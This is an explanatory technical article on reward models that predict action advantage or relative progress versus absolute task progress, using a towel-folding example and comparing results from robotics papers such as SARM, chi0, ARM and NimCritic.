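# Reward models that predict action advantage instead of absolute task progress

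## What reward, value and advantage mean

A reward model is a learned model that scores the behaviour of another system, such as a robot controller or a language model. Engineers use the scores to train that system, choose among its attempts, or detect when an attempt is going wrong. Many reward models estimate how much of a task is complete. Others judge whether the latest action made things better or worse, and researchers often call the result an advantage. The term has an exact definition in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Papers on reward models use it more loosely, for at least three quantities that agree on some tasks but differ on others, even in sign.

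### States, actions and rewards

In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a two-armed robot 120 seconds to pull one towel out of a pile, flatten it on a table, fold it four times and put it in a box. The *state* at any moment is the complete situation, including details as small as a crease on the underside of the cloth. The robot never has the full state. It has an *observation*, which *Part 1* of OpenAI's reinforcement learning tutorial defines as a partial description that may leave things out. For the laundry-folding robot of Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, the observation is three camera images plus the positions of the joints and grippers. Papers often write "state" where they strictly mean "observation", and the difference matters mostly when something important is out of view.

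An *action* is whatever the system does next. For a robot, it is usually an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands that the controller predicts together. The *policy* is the rule that chooses actions, normally by giving probabilities over the possible ones. An attempt at the task is a *rollout*, or episode.

The same vocabulary fits a language model working through a maths problem. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) treat the problem and the lines written so far as the state, and the next line as the action. Once the model has chosen a line, the new state is the old text with that line added. Chance plays no part in this change, so the steps are *deterministic*. Steps in handling cloth are not, since the same pull on the same corner may hold on one attempt and slip on the next.

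A *reward* is a number that the system receives at a step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an attempt. Many formulas shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language-model training usually sets γ to 1, which means no discount. Amin and colleagues also omit the discount.

Rewards can be sparse or dense. A sparse reward arrives only at the end, for example 1 for a folded towel or a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Most robot-learning systems rely on sparse rewards, according to a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. A sparse reward shows whether the towel got folded, but not which movements helped, did nothing or undid earlier work. A dense reward gives a number at every step or almost every step. Somebody has to write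 a formula for those numbers or train a reward model to produce them. In work on language models, an *outcome reward model* scores only the finished answer and a *process reward model* scores each step.

### Value, and better than average

The *value* of a state, written $V^\pi(s)$, is the return that policy π collects on average when it carries on from state s. With a sparse reward of 1 for success, this is simply the policy's chance of succeeding from there. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same average with one change: the system first takes action a, whether or not π would have chosen it, and π takes over afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

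$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the action is better than what the policy would do on average in that state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe advantage as a comparison with the policy's default behaviour. The advantages in any state average to zero when each action is weighted by how often the policy takes it. Even a very good policy therefore has some actions with negative advantage, unless all its options are equally good.

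Dayan and Singh, in *Improving Policies without Measuring Merits*, credit the term "advantage" to a 1993 report by Baird and illustrate it with a maze in which every move carries a penalty. Values in the maze range from 0 to the maximum distance to the goal, while the advantages might typically be −1, 0 or 1. Two actions can also rank in opposite orders by Q and by A. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, one half-written solution is more promising than another. A line added to the promising one lowers its chance of success by 0.05, and a line added to the other raises its chance by 0.20. The harmful line still has the higher Q because it was added to the more promising solution.

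### Estimating an advantage from one recording

Q and V are averages over many possible futures, and a recording contains only one. The usual way round this is to train a model of V and then compute an *n-step estimate*:

$$\hat{A}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage estimate is the sum of the rewards over the next N steps, plus the value of the state the attempt has reached by then, minus the value of the state it started from. It measures how much better or worse those N steps went than V predicted.

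Schulman and colleagues show that when N is small, the estimate depends heavily on the learned V and is correct on average only if V is the policy's true value. As N grows, the later value counts for less. If N extends to the end of the episode, the estimate is the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. An error in $V(s_t)$ then does little harm, since it shifts the estimate for every action in that state by the same amount, but the estimate includes the noise from everything that happened later. Schulman and colleagues' method, generalized advantage estimation, averages the estimates for all lengths and gives longer ones geometrically smaller weights. Amin and colleagues use N = 50 when they train on a particular task. In the earlier, much larger pre-training stage, they extend N to the end of the episode and accept more noise because this needs only one call to the value model.

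With their reward, a robot can make progress and still have a negative advantage. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the episode ends, success adds nothing, and failure adds a large penalty. For a successful attempt, the value to be learned is minus the number of steps remaining. (They rescale it to lie between −1 and 0, but this example uses the unscaled values.) Suppose the value is −60 at one moment and −52 ten steps later. The rewards over those ten steps add up to −10, so the estimated advantage is −10 + (−52) − (−60) = −2. The advantage is negative because the towel is only eight steps closer to done, when the policy would normally bring it ten steps closer in that time.

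### A towel episode in six frames

Suppose a towel-folding attempt is recorded as six frames, with true progress of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. Progress is the share of the whole task that is complete. *Grana* (2026), a reward model for long manipulation tasks, computes such a number by adding the estimated progress on the current subtask to the credit for finished subtasks. Between the third and fourth frames, the cloth slips out of the gripper and a finished fold falls open. The five changes in progress are +0.3, +0.3, −0.3, +0.3 and +0.4, which add up to 1.

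Suppose the only reward is 1 for a folded towel. The table shows the episode alongside made-up chances of success for two policies. The steady policy nearly always recovers from a slip, while the shaky one often does not. The value of the finished towel is taken to be its reward, 1.

| Frame | True progress | Change | Value, steady policy | Change | Value, shaky policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
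| 1 | 0 | | 0.80 | | 0.20 | |
| 2 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0.85 | +0.05 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.3 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| 4 (after the slip) | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.6 | +0.3 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| 6 | 1.0 | +0.4 | 1.00 | +0.10 | 1.00 | +0.30 |

The slip undoes the same amount of folding whichever policy continues, but it lowers the value by 0.05 for the steady policy and 0.30 for the shaky one. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point more generally, noting that the expected return can remain high after an achievement is lost if recovery is likely.

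### Three quantities called "advantage"

Liang and colleagues surveyed 114 robotic reward models and sorted them by what each model's output means, whatever name the method gives it. It makes sense to treat the word "advantage" the same way, because it can refer to any of the following.

The *true advantage* is Q − V as defined above. The policy and the task determine it, but nobody knows its exact value outside small artificial problems.

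A *difference of learned values* is the n-step estimate with a trained network in place of V. Amin and colleagues compute their advantages this way, as do Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026) with the "progress advantage" in *PF-RL*. The *PF-RL* network maps the current observation and the goal to points in a learned space. The value is minus the distance between them, in units of roughly one action chunk, and the advantage of a chunk is −1 plus the change in that value. A chunk that closes less than one unit of distance therefore scores below zero even if it brings the robot closer to the goal, as in the −60 to −52 example.

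*Relative progress* is the signed change in progress between two observations of the same attempt. In their work on "Advantage Reward Modeling", Mao and colleagues ask annotators whether the later of two observations is an advance (+1), a setback (−1) or neither (0), and call the answer an advantage label. The towel episode would get +1, +1, −1, +1, +1. They train a model on these labels, rebuild a progress curve from its output, and use the curve's rise over each action chunk, scaled for episode length, as an advantage estimate. Zhang and colleagues call this output "advantage-like" and group it with progress deltas, which seems more careful because the labels are not defined in terms of a policy or an expected return.

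These quantities differ much less when steps are deterministic and reward comes only at the end. Q for an action then equals the value of the state it leads to, so the true advantage is the later state's value minus the earlier one's. A learned difference matches the true advantage to the extent that the network estimates V accurately. Relative progress matches it if the progress score equals the policy's chance of success, which is nearly the case for the shaky policy in the table. Even for the steady policy, every change in value has the same sign as the change in progress.

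Progress and advantage can still have opposite signs. When a robot opens a crooked fold to redo it, less of the towel is folded than before, but the robot quite possibly has a better chance of finishing. A time penalty can cause the opposite mismatch, with positive progress and negative advantage.

An odder case appears in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on vision-language-action models, which are policies that turn images and an instruction into robot movements. If the reward at each step is the change in progress and the value is the progress still missing, then with no discount the estimated advantage is zero at every step of every attempt. When the towel slips, for example, the reward is −0.3 and the missing progress grows from 0.4 to 0.7, so the advantage is −0.3 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0. This value function rests on the assumption that the robot will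 eventually finish, so any progress lost now will be regained later. The correctly calculated advantage is therefore zero even though relative progress shows a clear setback. With a discount factor below 1, the estimates are negative for good and bad steps alike, as long as some of the task remains.

### Whose average, and how much luck

An advantage compares an action with a policy's average, so the same action can have different advantages under different policies. Setlur and colleagues consider a line in a maths solution that merely restates the question. A very capable solver succeeds about equally often before and after that line, so under its policy the line's advantage is close to zero. A real error may also have an advantage near zero, because this solver can recover from it. Under a very weak solver's policy, advantages are near zero because it fails whichever line comes next. Only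 a policy between these extremes has a chance of success that changes much from line to line.

The comparison policy can be hard to specify when the data are robot recordings. Amin and colleagues train their value model on everything collected so far, so their comparison policy is a mixture of human operators and earlier versions of the robot's policy. The same recorded action may be better than the average of one batch of data but worse than the average of the next.

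The return of an attempt can also depend on luck. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) opens with two people who buy lottery tickets, one of whom wins. Both choices had the same expected reward, so neither had an advantage over the other, even though the outcomes differed. The paper splits the return of any attempt into three parts: the value of the starting state, the advantages of the actions taken, and a luck term for each random step. The luck term is the value of the state that came up minus the average value of the states that could have come up. When steps are deterministic, this term is zero, and the advantages add up to the return minus the starting value. In the table, they add up to 0.20 for the steady policy and 0.80 for the shaky one, which is 1 minus the starting value in each case.

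When an action's outcome is random, the change in value reflects luck as well as the action. Suppose the shaky policy is at the third frame, with a 0.70 chance of success, and gives the towel a careless tug. Half the time the cloth holds and the chance rises to 0.80; the other half it slips and the chance falls to 0.40. The average chance of success after the tug is 0.60, so the tug's true advantage is −0.10. But in a recording where the cloth held, the value difference gives an estimate of +0.10, and a policy trained to repeat high-scoring actions would learn to tug. Relative progress has the same problem, since it also compares only the two observations that occurred.

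Language models don't have this problem, because adding the same line to the same text always gives the same result, but they have a related one. If the only evidence about a line is whether the finished answer was right, the estimate for that line also reflects the quality of every line after it, and a bad step that a later step repaired looks like a good one. Averaging over many completions from the same point reduces the error. This is practical with text, but with a robot someone would have to put the towel back exactly as it was.

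## Choosing what the model should predict

To find out which actions helped in a recorded attempt, an engineer can use a model that scores absolute progress at each moment, then subtract one score from another to get the change. Another kind of model takes two observations and predicts the change directly. A ranking model only orders the observations by progress.

At the slip in the towel episode, subtraction and direct prediction should both give −0.3. A ranking model would rank the frame before the slip above the one after it, but wouldn't reliably show how much of the folding came undone. Many ranking models give each item a hidden score, and training adjusts these scores until the difference between two of them predicts how often a judge prefers one item to the other. Liang and colleagues point out that these scores are meaningful only for ordering items like those in the training comparisons.

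Choosing between actions doesn't require the absolute level. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every state's value leaves every advantage unchanged, and so proposes training on value differences from the start. Setlur and colleagues object to Q-values for reasoning steps on similar grounds. But a change alone doesn't show how much of the task remains. Zhang and colleagues call the absolute score the most direct and reusable output, and note that users of a model that predicts changes usually have to add up its outputs to recover total progress.

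All of this assumes that the model has learned the right thing, which depends on its labels.

### Elapsed time as the label

Few recordings come with a progress score for every frame. Most absolute models therefore use elapsed time instead, according to *ProgressFlip* (2026), a paper on learning relative progress from human interventions. In a successful demonstration with T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, which rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. These labels take almost no effort to produce, and they are reasonable when a skilled operator moves steadily through a short task. The table applies them to the towel episode, assuming evenly spaced frames.

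| Frame | True progress | Change | Elapsed-time label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | 0 | |
| 2 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.3 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 4 (after the slip) | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | +0.3 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 6 | 1.0 | +0.4 | 1.0 | +0.2 |

The slip gets a label of +0.2, the same as every useful movement in the episode. Training a model to predict changes directly would not help if its labels were differences between these timestamps.

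The labels are also inconsistent. Frames 2 and 4 show the same amount of folding, but their labels are 0.2 and 0.6. If the model receives single frames and cannot tell these two apart, it minimizes squared error by predicting their average, 0.4. For frames 3 and 5 it would predict 0.6. Its score would then correctly fall from 0.6 to 0.4 at the slip, even though the labels rise there. A model that receives the whole video so far can match every label by tracking how long the robot has been working, and its score would then wrongly rise through the slip.

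On longer tasks, the labels conflict even when nothing goes wrong. In the T-shirt folding demonstrations used in *SARM* (Chen, Yu et al., 2025), flattening the shirt took a varying number of movements, so a fully flattened shirt could get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 when the labels were based on elapsed time.

### Adding stages

SARM, short for stage-aware reward modeling, ties the labels to events in the task. Annotators mark the frames where each subtask begins and ends. Chen and colleagues then work out the average share of recording time that each subtask takes across the whole dataset, written $\bar\alpha_k$ for subtask k. A frame in subtask k gets the label

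$$y_t = \bar\alpha_1 + \dots + \bar\alpha_{k-1} + \bar\alpha_k\,\tau_t$$

where $\tau_t$ runs from 0 at the start of the subtask to 1 at its end. If flattening takes half the time on average, a flattened shirt gets 0.5 in every recording, whether the flattening took a fifth of that recording or four fifths. The trained model has two parts. One predicts the current stage, and the other uses that prediction to estimate how far through the stage the robot is. To keep the model from simply reading off the time, Chen and colleagues mark the position of only the first frame in each input sequence, a precaution borrowed from an earlier reward model called ReWiND.

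Within a stage, the label still rises with elapsed time, so it would keep rising even if a fold fell open halfway through the folding stage. Chen and colleagues also excluded recordings with serious mistakes, such as an arm hitting the table heavily, so the training data contained few real setbacks. They added artificial ones by rewinding parts of the videos. This made little difference to accuracy on human demonstrations but improved it considerably on the robot's own attempts. The full model correctly classified 35 of 36 robot attempts as successes, partial successes or failures, compared with 30 for a version trained without rewinding and 27 for ReWiND, which uses frame numbers as labels.

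Chen and colleagues then used the model to improve a folding policy. For each action chunk in 200 hours of demonstrations, they subtracted the model's score before the chunk from its score after it. Chunks with a negative change got zero weight in training, chunks with a clearly positive change got full weight, and those in between got intermediate weight. The resulting policy folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. Plain behaviour cloning on the same 200 hours succeeded in 1 and 0 trials, respectively. With scores from ReWiND and the same weighting procedure, the policy succeeded in 6 and 3.

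Each condition had only twelve trials, but the gap between 8 and 0 is hard to attribute to luck. The ReWiND comparison is probably more useful, because both policies relied on subtracted absolute scores and the better-labelled model did better. That fits the view that subtraction can work if the scores are good enough.

Later systems changed the labels again. *SARM2* (2026) replaces the task-specific stages with a shared vocabulary of action primitives, so one model can cover many tasks. Mao and colleagues report a mean squared progress error of 0.0014 for their model trained on human judgements of better, worse or unchanged, compared with 0.0059 for SARM.

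### Does subtraction add too much noise?

The main technical argument for predicting changes directly is about random error. Suppose an absolute model's scores have a typical error of 0.05. If the errors at two moments are independent, their variances add, and the difference has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.07$$

In a long task, an action chunk may increase progress by only 0.02. With normally distributed errors, the difference between the progress predicted before and after the chunk would have the wrong sign about 39% of the time, and a policy trained on those signs would learn to avoid many useful actions.

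This is a real problem, but the calculation gives only limited support to direct prediction, because a direct model makes errors too. If its error were also 0.05, it would get the sign of a 0.02 gain wrong about 34% of the time, which is hardly better. Predicting the change directly helps a lot only if the model can estimate a small change much more accurately than a level. That is plausible, since someone comparing two photographs of a towel can often see which is more folded even if they can't say what percentage folded either one is, but it has to be shown for each model.

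The independence assumption is also doubtful. Two frames a second apart have the same lighting, camera angle and cloth. If the model overrates one because the towel is an unusual colour, it will probably overrate the other by a similar amount, and subtraction removes the shared part of the error. With a correlation of ρ between the two errors, the typical error of the difference is

$$0.05\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

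At ρ = 0.9 this comes to about 0.022, and the sign is wrong about 19% of the time. Any correlation above 0.5 makes the subtracted score more accurate than a direct prediction with an error of 0.05. Measuring over a longer interval also helps. If the robot gains 0.10 over five chunks, the sign is wrong only about 8% of the time, even with independent errors. However, the estimate no longer shows which of the five chunks produced the gain.

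Predicting changes directly also has a drawback when someone needs total progress, because adding up the predictions accumulates their errors. Fifty predictions with independent errors of 0.02 give a total with a typical error of about 0.14. A constant bias is worse, since overestimating each change by just 0.005 makes the total 0.25 too high after fifty steps. The predicted changes from A to B and from B to C also may not sum to the predicted change from A to C, whereas differences between absolute scores always add up this way.

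Some models reduce this problem by rescaling gains and losses. Robo-Dopamine compares a "before" image with an "after" image. According to Liang and colleagues, it expresses a gain as a fraction of the work remaining and a loss as a fraction of the work done. The towel's slip from 0.6 to 0.3 would be −0.5, because half the completed work is gone. Chained scores then stay between 0 and 1, though they can still drift within that range.

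*Grana* illustrates another weakness of adding up changes. In its example, a robot assembling a model airplane has finished six of nine steps when it drops a screw. If each moment is scored only as positive, negative or neutral, the total falls slowly after the drop and stays near its old level. If the bad stretch lasts long enough, the total can fall below 6/9, as if the robot had also undone some of the finished steps. The size of the loss has to come from another source because a plus or minus sign gives only the direction of the change.

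### Stage Advantage in χ0

In *χ0*, Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026) tested predicting advantage directly on pairs of two-armed robots that flatten, fold, sort and hang clothes. They argue that subtracting separate predictions amplifies the noise in each frame. They also argue that a single progress score becomes ambiguous in long tasks, because similar-looking states occur at different points. Their method, Stage Advantage, is designed to address both problems.

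Its central component is a vision-language model, f(s, s′ | stage), which takes images from two moments and predicts the relative progress from s to s′ within the current stage. Annotators divide each task into stages by hand: two for folding a T-shirt (flattening and folding), four for the sorting task and three for hanging. The model takes the stage as a number, such as 0 for flattening and 0.5 for folding. During training, Yu and colleagues pair a frame with another from the same episode, a random time span away, so that the model does not depend on one fixed interval. They then score the policy's training data with the trained model, tag the top 30% of samples as positive and the rest as negative, and train the policy with these tags.

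HKU MMLab's project web page, *χ0* (2025), compares three versions of the model, called "Value-diff", "Direct" and "Direct+Stage". Value-diff is a baseline modelled on RECAP, the training method of Amin and colleagues. It estimates progress from one frame at a time and subtracts the current estimate from the one 50 steps later. Direct predicts the change from a pair of frames, and Direct+Stage adds the stage label. Each policy had 10 trials on each of three types of garment.

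Yu and colleagues also measured how smooth the signals were, using "Mean Squared Temporal Difference", which is lower for smoother signals, and "Smooth Frame Ratio", which is higher for them. On folding and sorting, Direct+Stage was smoother than Value-diff and led to better policies, with fewer retries on the sorting task. On hanging, it was again smoother, but the policy did not improve to match. Adding the stage label made the hanging policy worse than with Direct alone, though Direct alone still beat Value-diff. Yu and colleagues suspect that the underlying policy's original training included too little hanging for it to benefit from a better signal.

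The results favour direct prediction, but the comparison has weaknesses. Yu and colleagues built the baseline themselves, and it predicts progress, whereas the value model of Amin and colleagues predicts the steps remaining, with a large penalty for failure. The experiment therefore compares two ways of getting relative progress and doesn't show how Stage Advantage would perform against Amin and colleagues' full method. The number of trials is also modest. With 30 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

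Stage labels may account for part of the gain. Yu and colleagues conclude from the folding and sorting results that direct prediction needs stage-aware labels to be robust. None of the three versions they compared combines stage labels with subtraction, which is roughly what SARM does. Without that version, we cannot tell how much of Direct+Stage's gain over Value-diff comes from the pairwise prediction and how much from knowing the stage.

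Smoothness is also weak evidence. In the towel episode, the elapsed-time labels rise by exactly 0.2 at every step, although the true progress was uneven, and they are wrong at the moment that matters most. This problem applies to Stage Advantage, which takes its training targets from the difference between timestamps. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes strictly steady progress, and they list a better source of labels as future work. Direct prediction may well have made their estimate less noisy, but they were still estimating elapsed time.

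Liang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison in one respect, because they queried the same general-purpose models in two ways. The models received either two observations from a video at a time or the video's observations in order, and in both cases had to identify moments when progress rose or fell.

| Model | Falls found, pairs | Fall alarms correct, pairs | Falls found, sequence | Fall alarms correct, sequence |
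|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36% | 33% | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | 26% | 24% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 29% | 20% | 69% |

The models detected more of the setbacks with the pair format but also raised far more false alarms. F1, which combines detection and false alarms into one score, was slightly higher with the sequence format for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and with the pair format for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The formats also differ in how much of the video the model receives, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prediction target either. Still, the pair format should have won clearly if comparing two frames were simply the easier task.

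### The case for absolute progress

An absolute score can show that a task is finished, whereas a relative score of zero could mean either that the towel is folded or that the robot is stuck. Absolute scores are also easy to reuse. Once each of the six towel frames has a score, subtraction gives the change between any of the fifteen pairs. The same scores can help someone choose the best attempts, discard bad data or decide when to stop the robot.

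Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification*, that training a model on comparisons teaches it to rank attempts but doesn't set a common scale for progress across tasks. Their model, NimCritic, learns from explicit credits, with each type of action weighted by how long it usually takes. An action that advances the task receives its full weight, and an attempt that engages the object without succeeding temporarily receives half. If a later action destroys the result, the earlier action loses its credit. Progress on a subtask is the credit still held divided by the total needed to finish. The label therefore falls when the towel slips, because the finished fold loses its credit.

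Xu and colleagues tested NimCritic on an existing benchmark, VPB, and on their own, LOOM, which has 300 attempts. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and labelled progress, combined over videos played forwards and backwards, and the accuracy in deciding whether the task ended in success. The table compares NimCritic with two alternatives. GVL asks a general-purpose model, here GPT-6 Sol, to judge the progress of frames in shuffled order. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (the 8B version) is a relative model.

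| Model | VPB, progress order | VPB, success accuracy | LOOM, progress order | LOOM, success accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NimCritic | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GVL | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

In a separate test on recorded robot evaluations, NimCritic retrieved 96.7% of the attempts that people had selected as successful, and Robo-Dopamine 2.0 retrieved 90.7%.

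These are strong results, particularly on completion, but they don't all come from predicting an absolute target. NimCritic has a separate output for completion with its own training labels. Relative models can have one too, such as VLAC, which Liang and colleagues describe as pairing a predicted change in progress with a "done" signal. On LOOM's videos of several subtasks, NimCritic also benefits from another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which first cuts the video into subtasks. RynnValue, a model that predicts the time remaining, scored 0.17 for progress order on those videos by itself and 0.86 when Xu and colleagues gave it the same cuts, compared with 0.95 for NimCritic. On the VPB attempts that include a setback, GVL with GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than NimCritic (0.71 against 0.66 on seen tasks, and 0.69 against 0.67 on unseen tasks).

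NimCritic also has the problems of chained predictions, because as it moves through a video it predicts each change relative to its own earlier estimate, then converts the result to an absolute score. Xu and colleagues taught it to recover from errors by training it with deliberately wrong earlier estimates, and found that this raised its VPB score for progress order from 0.59 to 0.67.

The common scale is partly a matter of convention. SARM divides progress among stages by their average duration, and *Grana* gives every subtask an equal share, so the same half-built airplane could get two different scores without either model making a mistake. NimCritic's scale also varies between videos, because when it combines subtasks in a finished video, it weights each one by the number of frames it took in that video. The first of two subtasks could therefore count for 0.2 in one attempt and 0.8 in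 another, the same range as for Chen and colleagues' flattened shirts. Rank correlation can't detect this variation, because it depends only on order.

*Grana* offers better evidence on the size of progress, since its tests measure numerical error. Its annotators mark subtask boundaries and any stretch where the robot performs poorly or loses progress. When the robot drops the screw, progress on that subtask returns to zero, but the six finished subtasks still count. On 50 tasks outside its training set, *Grana* had a root-mean-square error of 0.180, compared with 0.227 for Robometer, the strongest alternative. With 15 labelled airplane attempts for training and the rest of the model unchanged, estimating progress by subtask reduced the error from 0.462 to 0.382 of a subtask. The true progress curves follow *Grana*'s own rules for setbacks, which probably gives some advantage to a model designed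 around them.

*Grana*'s policy experiments bear on the noise argument because they all use differences between absolute scores. The first used changes in *Grana*'s score as rewards for offline reinforcement learning, which trains only on recorded attempts. The policy inserted a star-shaped piece in 65% of 20 trials, compared with 50% for the next-best reward model, and moved tubes to a rack in 67% of 12 trials, compared with 42%. In another experiment, all the newly collected attempts succeeded, so their outcomes could not show which actions were useful. Compared with plain behaviour cloning on the same data, weighting actions by the change in score raised success from 50% to 75% on the airplane and from 42% to 67% on a model car. Each gain is only three extra successes in 12 trials. Together with SARM's results, though, they show that subtraction can produce a usable training signal on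 tasks lasting several minutes.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that progress is easier to learn than success. The researchers trained models to score whole videos from three simulated manipulation tasks, predicting either success or failure, a continuous progress score, or a progress grade from 1 to 5. Robot policies then learned from one score at the end of each attempt. Both kinds of progress score worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, while the learned success-or-failure score did significantly worse. More accurate reward models also tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

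Lee and colleagues chose the five grades for their general model, RoboReward, because people can assign them more consistently than a continuous score. They then used RoboReward to train a real robot on two tasks, with 20 trials per result.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
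| Human | 75% | 90% |

The experiments provide good evidence for using graded progress instead of a yes-or-no reward, but little evidence about individual actions, since RoboReward scores only the finished attempt. Liang and colleagues gave the smaller 4B version successively longer portions of each video to test whether its grade followed the robot's progress. It detected only 4% of the drops in progress, because five grades are too coarse to register most changes. RoboReward's final scores were still good for picking out successful attempts, as the top-scoring tenth contained about twice the share of fully completed attempts that a random selection would.

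## Training on human labels of better, worse or unchanged

People can often tell whether a towel is more folded than it was a second ago, even if they can't quantify how folded it is. Mao and colleagues trained a reward model, ARM, on these easier judgements and used it to decide how strongly a towel-folding policy should imitate each recorded action.

### The three labels

Annotators label each short interval of a recording as an advance (+1), a setback (−1) or neither (0). Errors and failures count as setbacks, and a 0 usually means the robot was waiting. Unlike SARM's stages, these labels don't require a list of subtasks, so the same instructions would work for another task or for a recording that starts halfway through one.

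Progress and advantage seem to differ in a test recording from the ARM paper's supplement. Between 65 and 75 seconds, the robot adjusts an edge of the towel to prepare for the last fold. Mao and colleagues call this adjustment necessary, but it briefly takes the towel further from its final shape, so part of it gets −1. A necessary step would presumably have a positive advantage, or at least not a negative one. Training a policy on these labels does less to reinforce a step that the task requires.

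Annotators might label cases like this better if they watched the whole attempt first. In *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), a toolkit for assessing robot attempts, annotators do this before dividing the attempt into intervals of rising and falling progress, with no neutral label. This helps them tell brief fluctuations from real changes. But the instructions count any reversal of earlier progress as falling, so opening a crooked fold on purpose would probably still count as falling.

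### The model

ARM's reward model receives five observations taken one second apart, ending with the current one. Each observation combines camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and grippers, and the written instruction. CLIP, a pretrained network that relates images to text, turns the images into numerical features. Small networks then convert the three kinds of input into vectors of equal length, which the model adds together. An eight-layer transformer processes the resulting sequence, so the model can use recent history to interpret a frame that would be ambiguous by itself.

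One output of the model classifies the change between each observation and the next as +1, 0 or −1. Mao and colleagues train this output with cross-entropy, a standard loss that penalizes the model for giving the correct label a low probability.

Another output estimates the probability that the task is complete, which the change labels alone can't show. Finished frames are rare in a recording that lasts over a minute, so a detector could be right most of the time by always predicting "not finished". The completion output therefore uses focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that shrinks the penalty on examples the model already classifies confidently and correctly. This gives the rare and difficult frames more influence on training.

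Human labels are needed only for the model's initial training. The trained model then labels further recordings, and its predictions become additional training data. This is cheaper than human labeling, but it copies any systematic mistakes the model makes into the new labels.

### Adding up the changes

To score a whole recording, Mao and colleagues split it into non-overlapping clips, predict the change in each clip in parallel and add up the results. If the task is complete at the end, they set the final progress value to 1 and use the accumulated changes to fill in the earlier values.

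They don't give a formula for the scale, but the recording with the towel edge suggests one. Predicted progress is 86.15% at 69 seconds and 84.62% at 70 seconds, which match 56/65 and 55/65. The curve apparently moves in equal steps. If $y_i$ is the label for interval i, and the labels in a finished episode add up to N, then progress after t intervals is

$$P_t = \frac{y_1 + y_2 + \dots + y_t}{N}$$

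In the six-frame towel episode, the labels add up to 3, and the reconstructed progress is 0, 0.33, 0.67, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. These values are all within 0.07 of the true ones, although the annotator never gave a number.

Fixing both ends of the curve also limits drift, since wrong labels can bend the curve but can't make a finished towel end at 0.7 or 1.3. But N is unknown until the episode ends, so a robot that is still working can use the individual labels but not the curve. Mao and colleagues describe the end point only for attempts that finish, so it is unclear how they scale a failed attempt or a recording of part of the task.

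The six-frame episode is a favourable case because its gains and losses are of similar size, but cloth can come undone much faster than a robot can fold it. Suppose a towel takes 40 seconds of steady work to fold, and after 30 seconds a fold that took 10 seconds to make falls open in one second. The robot takes 10 seconds to remake the fold and 10 more to finish. With one label per second, there are fifty labels of +1 and one of −1, so N is 49.

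| Moment | True progress | Sum of labels | Reconstructed progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slip | 0.75 | 30 | 0.61 |
| After the slip | 0.50 | 29 | 0.59 |
| Fold remade | 0.75 | 39 | 0.80 |
| Finished | 1.00 | 49 | 1.00 |

The slip undoes a quarter of the task, but the curve barely dips, and remaking the fold looks like new progress. *Grana* illustrates the same weakness with a dropped screw. This weakness may not do much harm when the curve is used only to choose actions for imitation, since the change at the slip is still negative and remaking a fallen fold is worth copying. It is a bigger problem for monitoring a robot or comparing two half-finished attempts.

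Equal steps also hide differences in the size of gains. If one sweep of the arm flattens the towel in a second, and five small tugs do the same in five seconds, each tug gets as much credit as the sweep.

Asking annotators for numbers would preserve the size of each change. *HELP* (2026), a method for improving robot policies after their initial training, has annotators mark where progress starts, stops or reverses and assign signed progress values at those moments. They choose fewer numbers than if they scored every frame, but they still have to decide how much progress a fold represents.

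In *Event2Reward* (2026), people and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, independently mark events in robot recordings, including stalls, losses of progress that are never recovered, and losses that are fully recovered. These marks specify which observations to compare and which shows more progress, and the reward model learns progress scores from the comparisons. In the 40-second example, marking a full recovery would put the remade fold at the same level as before the slip, so the loss and the later gain would have to cancel, which ARM's labels can't guarantee.

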